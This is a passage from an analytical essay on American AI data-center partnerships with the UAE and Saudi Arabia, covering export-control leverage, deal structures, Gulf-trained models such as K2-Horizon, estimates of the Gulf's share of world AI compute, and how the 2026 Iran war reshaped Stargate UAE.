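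Supporters have China in mind as the alternative partner. Huawei opened a cloud data center in Riyadh in 2023, and Chavez warns that the time for locking in good terms may be running out as Chinese chips improve. Soliman wrote in December 2025 that China could not yet make and deploy advanced chips abroad at gigawatt scale, but might close the gap within a few years. Until China can supply a gigawatt campus, Washington can refuse one without losing the project to Beijing. After that, the rulers will have an alternative, and American influence over them will weaken even if Washington has agreed to everything. The supporters' best reply is that a country with years of American software, staff and contracts would find it hard to switch by then.

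### Four deals with different degrees of control

How much hold the United States has depends on the contract. Chavez compares four projects as they stood in October 2025, before later changes to the export rules:

| Project | Who runs the computing | Who controls the site | Special safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | G42 | A binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and other American firms | G42 | A framework between the two governments |
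| Amazon and Humain | Amazon | Not disclosed | None made public |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | Humain | None made public |

The Microsoft deal is the strictest. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies signed an agreement, with input from both governments, to obey American export law and prevent diversion. A joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, it can face financial penalties, and Microsoft can take it to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court. This is one of the few arrangements in the Gulf under which someone outside the ruler's control can decide a dispute. However, the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects.

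In the Nvidia deal, by contrast, Humain is to own and operate everything. Saudi officials have described the planned 500 MW of computing as a sovereign asset for training national models. Nvidia sells the chips and their software but does not decide what Humain runs on them. Chavez judges that this deal gives the host country the most autonomy and carries a higher risk that its aims will diverge from America's. Washington could still withhold future shipments, but it could not easily stop Humain from using chips already delivered.

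### Dependence in the other direction

The main objection is that American companies may come to need the Gulf as much as the Gulf needs them. Chavez, who broadly favors the partnerships, writes that they could "invert leverage". Gulf money already helps finance American AI companies and their data centers. A chip company might serve a rich foreign buyer before an American public agency, and a cloud company might keep quiet about human rights to protect its contracts. Gulf investors might press for looser export rules, directly or through the American firms that depend on them.

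Some of these ties already exist. The Emirati fund MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have both invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Soliman, who adds that such investments give Gulf states insight into new technology and can lead to its transfer. The UAE is also investing in OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States. If Washington withheld chips to punish Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could lose capacity at one of its own sites and offend one of its funders, so it would have good reasons to argue against the punishment.

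Soliman replies that losing a data center would hurt but would not cause anything like an oil shock. Companies can copy data, build spare capacity and move computing jobs to another country, and the planned Gulf sites will be spread over several operators and power grids. In the earlier paper, he calls for a "both-and" approach, in which the United States builds as fast as it can at home and in the Gulf as well. He agrees that relying on foreign partners alone would be an unacceptable risk.

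This reply works if there are enough free chips elsewhere, but companies are going to the Gulf because power and data centers are scarce. If every American site were full, OpenAI could not move a gigawatt of work from Abu Dhabi to Texas. The industry as a whole could cope more easily than a single company with much of its capacity in one country, since Soliman expects all six Gulf monarchies together to take 5–10% of new AI chips over the next decade.

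Moving the computing would not end the financial dependence either. Soliman would deepen it, because he wants Gulf money to move faster through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. He also wants Washington to treat the Gulf states as trusted AI allies with predictable access to chips. Builders need predictable access before they spend billions, but a supplier that promises never to interrupt deliveries gives up much of its power over the customer. If the theory of influence is right, Washington would lose influence by making the Gulf states too confident of their supply, because its influence depends on their worrying somewhat about losing it.

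### What the Gulf governments want

The Gulf governments have their own reasons for building, which do not include becoming easier for Washington to influence. The first is the need for income after oil. The UAE published a national AI strategy in 2017 that, according to Ray and colleagues, projects that AI will add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy. Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's program for reducing its dependence on oil, dates from 2016. AI data centers suit both plans because they turn cheap energy into something a country can sell abroad without a pipeline or tanker.

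Both governments want to export AI services as well as use them. The UAE hopes to sell compute to customers in Africa, Asia and Europe, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has said it wants to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Sheikh Tahnoon said the Abu Dhabi agreement would strengthen the UAE's position as a hub for advanced research. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, described his country as a trusted partner that would help spread American technology "in the UAE and beyond", according to the UAE Embassy.

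Eric Xing, who heads Abu Dhabi's AI university, makes a similar argument about ideas. He told Fortune (2025) that the university spreads American research habits such as openness and intellectual freedom, and that without such institutions other countries would set the direction. Xing works for an Emirati state institution, and intellectual freedom at a university does not mean that the country allows it. Still, graduates and researchers may bring American ways of working to places that a chip contract would not reach.

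Another argument concerns fairness. If only the United States and China hold large amounts of compute, every other country has to rent it on their terms and can lose access in a dispute with either of them. A government with chips on its own soil is less exposed. Fortune (2025) reported that Kwon made this point at a forum in Malaysia, saying that "infrastructure is destiny". He was speaking as a seller, but many governments outside the Gulf share the worry, and it is hard to see why Americans alone should decide which countries may hold such an important resource.

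Critics can accept all this and still object that the case for the UAE having compute is made on behalf of the country, while a few members of its ruling families would decide how to use it. Foreigners make up 89% of the population, according to Ray and colleagues, so even an elected Emirati government would leave most residents without a vote. The fairness argument is stronger for India or Brazil, where the people who are supposed to benefit can vote out the government that holds the chips.

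The Gulf governments' aims are also in tension with the American argument. Soliman names national power and geopolitical leverage among their main motives and writes that selling both energy and compute could give them more bargaining power in the coming decades. Abu Dhabi hopes to become indispensable to the United States, while Washington hopes to keep Abu Dhabi dependent. Each may get part of what it wants, and the balance of dependence could shift as the campuses grow.

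### The conditions for success

Soliman mostly worries that the partnership will move too slowly. He wants Washington to make quick, predictable decisions on exports and investment. He also says the Gulf states should link their power grids, agree on common data rules and train more engineers. He warns that without skilled people and customers, they could end up with expensive buildings that nobody uses, like China's "ghost cities".

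Chavez thinks the greater danger is that the sites will succeed and gradually escape American oversight. He calls this drift, and gives the example of an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then some power and cooling, then another building. Every step looks small and follows the rules, so none triggers a new review. After some years, the site is far larger than anything American officials ever assessed. Local practices can also drift, as a government trains its own models and sets its own rules for data and surveillance without any chip leaving the country.

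Chavez proposes safeguards at three levels. Governments would agree on how much compute may go where and for what purposes. Approved data centers would accept regular audits and inspections. Contracts between companies would apply the rules day to day, as Microsoft's contract with G42 does. The United States would also need many more officials, because in late 2025 it had no central body to monitor how customers abroad used American AI technology. He warns that without such measures the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

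He would give countries whose legal systems cannot support oversight only limited access to frontier AI, under direct contractual control and with monitoring while the systems run. They would get no access if the main risks remain. His test would put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in this group. A data center that Humain runs by itself would be hard to reconcile with these limits.

Chavez sees the Gulf's speed as an advantage, noting that centralized leadership lets these governments commit billions within months, while democracies have to get budgets through a legislature. Soliman praises the Gulf funds for the same reason. But a ruler who can make such a commitment without anyone's approval can also abandon it that way, so an American company that signs with him gets a fast decision but gives up the protection of a slower process.

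Even a strict system would restrain the rulers only where an American government chose to use it. The published promises mainly cover the diversion of technology, security rules and investment. If the Emirati police used a model that did not come from OpenAI to track peaceful critics at home, the UAE could still be keeping every one of those promises, and an administration that valued it as an ally might not object. The people under surveillance would have no way to make Washington use the means it had to object.

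## The argument that hosting data centers gives rulers little power

Skeptics doubt that so many chips will make the Gulf's rulers more powerful, as both critics and supporters of the campuses assume. They argue that a ruler can own the land, the buildings and the power plants and still depend on foreigners for the chips, the software, the best models and most of the people who understand them. Some add that the AI power worth worrying about belongs to a few American companies and to the American and Chinese governments, and that more centers of compute elsewhere might help keep them in check.

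### Tenants of a foreign supply chain

In Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), Colin Powers argues that the Gulf monarchies remain dependent and that the data centers are the latest service they provide to American power. In 1933, Standard Oil of California won an oil concession in Saudi Arabia. After 1974, the Gulf states put their oil earnings into Wall Street banks, and in the past two decades their funds helped finance Silicon Valley. Powers finds that these investments brought little technology or industry to the Gulf. The new deals do bring machines there, but he still calls the relationship "subordination to the US private sector".

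Under a November 2025 agreement, Humain may buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so trouble at one American company can upset a national plan. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. People in California and Washington made that decision and the ones that followed. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Gulf governments' more immediate worry was whether Washington would now approve fewer exports. Soliman told Hancock that the deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, but to check its customers more closely and announce fewer new deals. NPR reported that Nvidia's board brought Huang back less than two weeks after he resigned. By then, members of Congress were using the affair to push for tighter chip controls.

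Powers reports that Gulf AI companies also cannot find enough skilled workers, despite offering huge salaries. The American partners' finances are another weak point. Oracle has borrowed billions to build data centers that OpenAI has promised to lease, and OpenAI can keep that promise only if investors keep funding it. The two companies will operate Stargate UAE, so if they ran into financial trouble, Abu Dhabi could be left with a very large data center without a main tenant.

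This dependence limits some kinds of power more than others. A ruler who cannot get new chips still has the ones already installed. A financial crash might even help him, because it would cut his rental income but could leave the machines behind, perhaps at a low price. These customers also have some influence in Washington. Powers himself reports that shortly before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. This does not prove that the money bought the chips, but such a large financial tie between a chip customer and the president's family is unusual.

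Figures on training compute seem to support the skeptics more strongly. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg totals the estimated training compute of notable models by country, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The database leaves out models without a published or estimated figure, and Poleg warns that it is not a census of national capability. More important here, the method assigns each model to the country of the organization behind it, so a model OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would still count as American. The figures therefore show who makes frontier models, which is the skeptics' point, but not where the machines that train them are located.

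### What the Gulf has trained

If the Gulf states could train frontier models of their own, they would be more than tenants. Both have tried for several years.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, built Falcon 180B, which was among the largest open-weight models in the world in 2023. The institute's recent work is more specialized. Falcon-Emirati, introduced in October, is designed for the Emirati dialect and culture (Alsuwaidi, *Falcon-Emirati*, 2026). It has 7 billion parameters, or weights (Al-Ittihad, *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026). A model that small can be useful to a ministry or a phone company, but it does not compete with frontier models.

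Saudi Arabia's main family of models is ALLaM, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority began and Humain took over. Several early versions started from the weights of Llama 2, a model by the American company Meta, and were trained further on Arabic. In September 2026, the kingdom turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to the headline of Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). This gives Riyadh a second foreign supplier, but it is a poor sign for the kingdom's independence because Arabic is the one field where a Saudi developer should have an advantage.

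The strongest Gulf models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In 2025, it released K2 Think, a compact reasoning model that *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants* (Bordoloi, 2025) presented as a rival to much larger Western systems. The model was only modestly independent of foreign technology, since its developers built it on Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

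On September 3, 2026, the university released K2-Horizon, a family of six models that it trained from scratch. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them at a time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave it 47 points on its general index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Two of Anthropic's models led the index that week, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was third with 62 points. Meta had released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, so the frontier was also moving quickly.

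The developers' own paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), has more detailed comparisons. The table shows scores out of 100 on four of its tests. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, and the last column gives the best score among three closed American models.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using office and web tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
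| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Research problems in physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 |

K2-Horizon does well at routine work with software and badly at hard science. The comparison makes it look slightly stronger than it is, because the three closed models exclude the two that led the Artificial Analysis ranking. The results show that the UAE has nearly caught up with the better open-weight models on many practical tasks but remains clearly behind the frontier. The gap is widest in scientific reasoning, which may also matter most for military research and for building the next generation of AI.

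The model was built largely with foreign technology. Its developers, the K2 Team, trained it on Nvidia H200 chips. For the mathematics in the training data, they used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to generate solutions to about 250 million problems. The last stage of training used examples mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Training on other models' output is a good way to catch up with them but a less promising way to overtake them. This dependence is also weaker than dependence on chips, because nobody can take back weights that are already public.

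The team still needed expertise. It wrote its own training software, tried a new design in one of the smaller models, and returned the largest model to an earlier saved state 40 times during its main training, mostly after sudden jumps in the error rate. People with this experience can do it again with more chips. According to Powers, the university also has a research lab in Sunnyvale, California, so it is less clear how many of them work in the Emirates.

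A rough calculation shows how little compute this took. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The largest K2-Horizon model has 23.6 billion active parameters and processed about 17 trillion tokens before its final tuning, so

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times as many as K2-Horizon. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has room for roughly 100,000 newer chips, which could do all the computation for K2-Horizon in less than a day. In practice, no team would spread a model of this size over so many chips. But if the Emirati state got even a tenth of that first phase for its own use, its researchers could attempt a far larger training run. The present gap is weaker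 evidence about the future than the skeptics suggest, because it comes partly from a shortage of compute, which the campuses would relieve.

### The power of the companies and of Washington

Skeptics also object that the debate focuses on the wrong people. Powers traces how American research moved from the state to a few companies. Federal spending on research and development fell from nearly 2% of GDP in the mid-1960s to about 0.5% by the mid-2010s, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta took over much of the planning of new technology. The Pentagon came to rely on them for cloud computing, surveillance and AI. Powers concludes that Washington has handed leadership of AI development to these companies and now largely serves their interests. If he is right, an American license protects the public less than it seems.

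Amodei, who runs one of these companies, partly agrees. AI companies control large data centers, train the best models and have contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle manipulate. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can restrain them. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability. But he considers the companies less dangerous than the host states because they lack a state's legitimacy and apparatus.

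That reason does not apply in the Gulf. Humain's chairman is also the Saudi prime minister, so the company has a state behind it, but it lacks a frontier model. A partnership with a company like OpenAI, which has frontier models but no police force, could give each side what it lacks. This makes it hard to treat the companies' power as a reason not to worry about the rulers.

Governments can also overrule the companies. Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council (2026), argues that whoever has legal authority over a model's owner has authority over the model, wherever it runs. His example is from June 2026, when the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic because foreign nationals might get access to its technology. The company responded by disabling its two most capable models worldwide. China has similar authority over its own developers, who must register their models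 with the state before releasing them.

This is strong evidence that hosting a data center does not mean controlling the AI in it. An Emirati ministry that relied on either model would have lost access that day, even if the chips were nearby. It also makes the word "unaccountable" harder to apply. American voters can remove a president who misuses such authority, but the staff of a hospital in Jordan or Kenya that loses a model cannot. For people outside both countries, an order from Washington may be as hard to appeal as one from Abu Dhabi.

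A ruler with little power over the rest of the world can still have almost complete power over the people he governs. Most skeptical arguments rank states and companies by the first kind of power. But someone in Riyadh whom the police are tracking with AI is no better off because a company in California is more powerful than the police.

### Whether more centers of compute would be a check

Baloch draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Anthropic case. He reasons that if two governments can switch off the world's best models, other countries need AI that requires neither government's permission. He thinks the Gulf can help provide it because its sovereign wealth funds do not depend on American or Chinese investors. The funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala. He compares the Gulf's dealings with the United States and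 China to the Non-Aligned Movement, through which India's Jawaharlal Nehru and others tried to stay out of the Cold War blocs.

Baloch also makes a cultural argument. More than 400 million people speak Arabic as their first language, but it makes up only about 0.6% of the training data of leading models. A medical model trained on data from American patients may give bad advice in Amman. Baloch is a partner at a venture capital fund headquartered in Abu Dhabi, so he would gain from the growth he describes. But he calls the supply of talent "the binding constraint", says that no Gulf developer has reached the frontier, and admits that the Gulf still has to buy its chips and best models from the two countries whose control its spending is supposed to help it escape.

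That admission exposes a conflict in the skeptical case. If the Gulf states depend on an American supply chain, they cannot act as a check on the United States, because Washington can cut them off. If they become independent enough to act as a check, the worry about unaccountable rulers returns. A skeptic can argue that the states are dependent now and will become a check later, but cannot use both claims at once to show that the campuses are harmless.

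A third supplier might still be useful without matching the first two. A country that fell out with Washington could rent compute in Abu Dhabi, provided the chips there ran models that Washington could not disable. K2-Horizon may help such a country more than Stargate UAE. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported that MBZUAI published the model's weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. Anyone with enough chips can run it without asking the UAE. The release therefore spreads power more widely than a campus does, because a campus's host and operators decide who may use it.

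Amodei accepts part of the reasoning about balance. He thinks only a comparably powerful AI could defend a country against another country's AI-guided drones, cyberattacks or propaganda, which is a reason for wanting more than one power to have such AI. But he doubts a balance would last, since the leading power may extend its lead. Even if the balance held, he writes, each power could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. He compares this to the rival autocratic blocs in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

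The best answer to the argument for more centers of AI power is that rivals can deter a ruler from attacking his neighbors but have much less reason to stop him from mistreating his subjects, and may ignore it to keep him on their side. Spreading compute among countries would help most where someone inside each country can also refuse the government. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia became AI powers, the world could depend less on the United States, but Emiratis and Saudis could become more dependent on their rulers.

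### What would prove the skeptics wrong

The clearest refutation of this argument would be a frontier model that a Gulf institution trained and owned. Work on one is under way, and scores rose quickly from one K2 model to the next, from 17 to 47 points, but the remaining gap is probably the hardest to close. An American model trained in the Gulf would not be as clear a refutation. Elon Musk has announced a 500 MW data center with Humain, and Powers expects xAI to train its own models in Saudi Arabia soon. The kingdom would then host frontier training, which goes beyond running finished models, but xAI would still own the result.

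A domestic supply of advanced chips would refute the skeptics more thoroughly, but it is much further off. Powers mentions a $2 billion venture between the Chinese company Lenovo and Alat, a PIF subsidiary, to make servers, but a server factory uses chips made by other companies. A TSMC factory in the Gulf, which Soliman has proposed, would come closer, although it would still depend on foreign machines and engineers. A large supply of good Chinese chips would free the rulers from relying on any one foreign government, though it would not make the Gulf self-sufficient either.

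Advances in AI made elsewhere could make up for the Gulf's shortage of skilled people. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of the code at Anthropic, and that it may be only one or two years before a generation of models can build the next one without human help. His view that host countries cannot advance the frontier holds only as long as human researchers are essential. If models learn to do that research, a Gulf state that can obtain and run them without their owner's consent could replace the researchers it lacks with the chips and electricity it is already buying.

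## How much of the world's AI compute the Gulf is likely to hold

Chips are of no use to a government until they are installed and running, and in early December 2026 the Abu Dhabi campus had none in service. Khazna, G42's data center company, had just finished the first two buildings, which will provide 200 MW. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers move in. The larger figures in the announcements are for capacity planned over the next several years, when other countries will also be building.

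### What exists and what is still a plan

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. That site is more than a year late, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and company statements. Epoch expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, which looks early. It assumed that work on the other eight buildings would begin around the end of 2025 and take about 18 months per building, as it did for the first two. But a year later Khazna was still mobilizing for the next phase, so mid-2028 or later is more plausible.

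Companies also keep announcing new projects. In December, Centix Global AI signed a framework agreement for a campus in Al-Ain, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

| UAE, December 2026 | Project | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Nothing yet at the new campus | 0 |
| Built, in testing | First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW |
| Nearly complete | Khazna's site in Ajman | 100 MW |
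| Builders preparing | Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW |
| Announced | Rest of the 5 GW campus | 4 GW |
| Announced | Al-Ain campus | 200 MW |

The table leaves out the country's older data centers. It also has no line for financed projects, because the partners have said little about who is lending the money. Reuters put the price of the first gigawatt at $30 billion, while Epoch estimates $37.9 billion.

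Saudi Arabia's data centers drew 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a press release that quotes the communications ministry. That figure covers more than 60 facilities of every kind, so AI chips probably account for only part of it. Humain had planned to open sites of about 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter, according to a list of Gulf projects from the events company Informa Connect. Those sites would have opened too late to be included in the ministry's figure.

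| Saudi Arabia | Project | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, early 2026 | All data centers, AI and other | 467 MW |
| Under construction | First part of the Oxagon campus | 100 MW |
| Planned chip order | Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia | up to 84 MW |
| Financed | Chips, under a November 2026 loan | about 25 MW |
| Financed | Grid connections, under a second loan | up to 1 GW |
| Announced | Humain's goal for 2030 | 3 GW |
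| Announced | Humain's pipeline for 2034 | 6.6 GW |

Adding these lines together would result in double counting, because the chips may go into buildings that appear elsewhere in the table, and Humain's goals include most of the smaller projects.

The two loans to Humain come from the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, and total up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on an investment site, reports that 1.1 billion riyals is for about 25 MW of chips and 1.4 billion is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections. The grid work could eventually serve 40 times as much computing as the chip loan covers. Neither the fund nor Humain has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

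Even the 25 MW will need other funding. Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE implies a cost of about $38 million per megawatt, including chips and buildings. At that price, 25 MW would cost about $950 million, more than three times the chip loan. The loans suggest that Saudi Arabia is preparing for a large buildout, but they are weaker evidence that it has paid for one.

### From megawatts to chips

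Humain's deal with Nvidia provides a way to convert power into chips. The company expects up to 84 MW to run about 27,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), so

84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip.

At that rate, a gigawatt can run about 320,000 chips and the full Abu Dhabi plan about 1.6 million. The chip loan would cover about 8,000.

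American sites fit more chips into a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists recent additions at three of them that work out to 2.0 to 2.3 kW per Nvidia B300, the chip Humain will install first. At that rate, a gigawatt would power well over 400,000 B300s. Epoch's power figures exclude cooling, while Humain's may include it. Humain's order also includes Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which needs more power per chip.

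By the same conversion, the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain may buy over three years would need about 1.9 GW, which was the company's goal for 2030 until it raised the figure. Reaching 3 GW would take nearly a million chips.

Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same work. It estimates that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will provide 253,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data center in the world had between 200,000 and 300,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Epoch, and the largest center's total has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

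The largest AI data center by power capacity is currently Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it second at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. An apparently newer Epoch AI list ranks it first again, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The new buildings in Abu Dhabi have about a sixth of that power.

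The full Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million if trends held, so the cluster would come close to what a frontier developer needs. It would still be much smaller than the biggest American sites. Epoch expects a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and at least four other American sites should exceed 1.5 GW.

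### The ranking that put the UAE second in the world

These figures are hard to reconcile with an August 2025 ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, which placed the UAE second among the world's "AI superpowers" and Saudi Arabia third, ahead of China. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported that TRG credited the UAE with more than 188,000 AI chips and 6,400 MW of power capacity. TRG also credited it with 23.1 million H100-equivalents of compute.

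The numbers cannot all refer to the same machines. Dividing 23.1 million by 188,000 gives 123 H100-equivalents per chip, while Epoch's data for American sites imply about 2.5 for a B300. At that rate, 188,000 of Nvidia's best chips would provide fewer than half a million H100-equivalents. The 23.1 million total is also too large because Epoch estimated in November 2025 that chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

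TRG almost certainly counted planned clusters as if they were running. One of its sources was an Epoch data set that lists both planned and existing clusters, and the 6,400 MW figure makes sense only if it includes the 5 GW campus. Construction workers had been on that site for about two months when the ranking came out. TRG's scores also counted company activity and government readiness, not just compute. The ranking is worthless as evidence of what the Gulf states hold, but it does show how much they had announced.

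### The share today and around 2030

The Gulf's share depends on the world total, and estimates of that total differ widely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and about 370 GW by 2031. The Carnegie paper on a coalition of democracies, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, cites an Epoch estimate of roughly 100 GW for 2030. The announced Gulf total below adds 5 GW in the UAE to the 3.5 GW of large Saudi projects that Europe 2031 lists.

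| Gulf capacity | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 GW, first part of Stargate UAE | 30 GW, start of 2026 | 0.7% |
| 8.5 GW, announced | 370 GW, 2031 | 2.3% |
| 8.5 GW, announced | 100 GW, 2030 | 8.5% |

Measuring by power slightly understates the Gulf's current share of compute, because its new chips are faster than the world average. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March. The 253,000 in Abu Dhabi would be 1.3% of that, and somewhat less of today's larger total. The Gulf's advantage in chip speed will shrink as other countries install the same chips.

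The two world forecasts are for dates one year apart, but that explains only part of the gap between them. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow to 25% a year by 2031, which would put its 2030 total at around 300 GW, three times the Carnegie figure. The forecasts differ mainly in how fast they expect the world to build until then. Reaching Carnegie's 100 GW by 2030 from 30 GW takes growth of about a third a year. Europe 2031 says capacity is currently growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would take the world past 100 GW in 2027.

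Europe 2031 bases its forecast on how many chips the industry can make. It started with a projection of 435 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and lowered it because of bottlenecks in chipmaking. The most important bottleneck is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 expects about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 GW, so the forecast of 370 GW is physically possible.

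But chips also need electricity. Epoch finds that AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average. At 70%, 370 GW would consume about 2,300 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of what the United States generated in 2023. Utilities would have to connect all 370 GW within a few years.

Global AI capacity also seems to be growing somewhat more slowly than the faster forecast. The sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* accounted for about 44% of global AI compute in September 2026 and now have 15.7 GW. That suggests a world total of about 36 GW, or somewhat more, since Epoch mostly leaves out older sites, whose chips need more power for the same work. Growth of 2.2-fold a year would have brought the total close to 60 GW by now. The 2030 figure could easily fall between the two forecasts.

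Soliman's estimate that the six Gulf monarchies will take 5–10% of new chips fits the lower world total much better than the higher one. If the world builds 300 GW by 2030, the two states would have to build far more than they have announced to get such a share. Europe 2031 points out that chip factories already run near full capacity, so a country that attracts more data centers mainly takes chips from other places and adds little to the world total.

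### How fast the UAE can build

The best argument for expecting a larger Gulf share is how quickly data centers can be built there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center over twelve years in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. They estimate that a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 months in the United States and 42 months in Germany. These figures are based on completed and announced projects and exclude early planning and land permits.

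In the model, a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, $441 million. Chips earn the most when they are new, and a full 100 MW site can bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a company has good reason to go wherever it can get power soonest.

The UAE comes out slightly ahead of the United States. Two months cannot account for all of that lead, because American projects would have to speed up by nine months to overtake it. But the UAE is not always faster in practice. OpenAI brought the first 147 MW of its Texas site online in 13 months, while the first buildings in Abu Dhabi took about 18 months to construct and have yet to open. The site in Ajman shows that Emirati projects can also fall far behind schedule.

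All these estimates are for a country at peace. The main results exclude the war with Iran, which is treated separately.

### The 2026 war and the redesign

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. The March strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still disrupting the company's cloud services in the region six months later, according to Reuters. The damaged sites were part of an ordinary commercial cloud, which shows that a data center can become a target even if it does no military work.

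In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE by name. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and was a target during the war, so the American presence both helps protect the campus and puts it at risk.

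Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Reuters spoke to six people who knew about the review, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them described a likely move from a single campus to scattered sites. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with some added protection.

Officials are also considering:

- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam incoming weapons
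- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground buildings
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule. G42 did not confirm any of the changes, but told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the standards for critical infrastructure.

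Dispersal would limit what a single strike could destroy, but it would also leave the sites less suited to frontier training than the original design, even if the national total stayed the same. Large-scale training needs fast links, which are easier to provide on one campus than between distant sites. Scattered sites totaling 5 GW could still handle questions and run AI agents for millions of customers.

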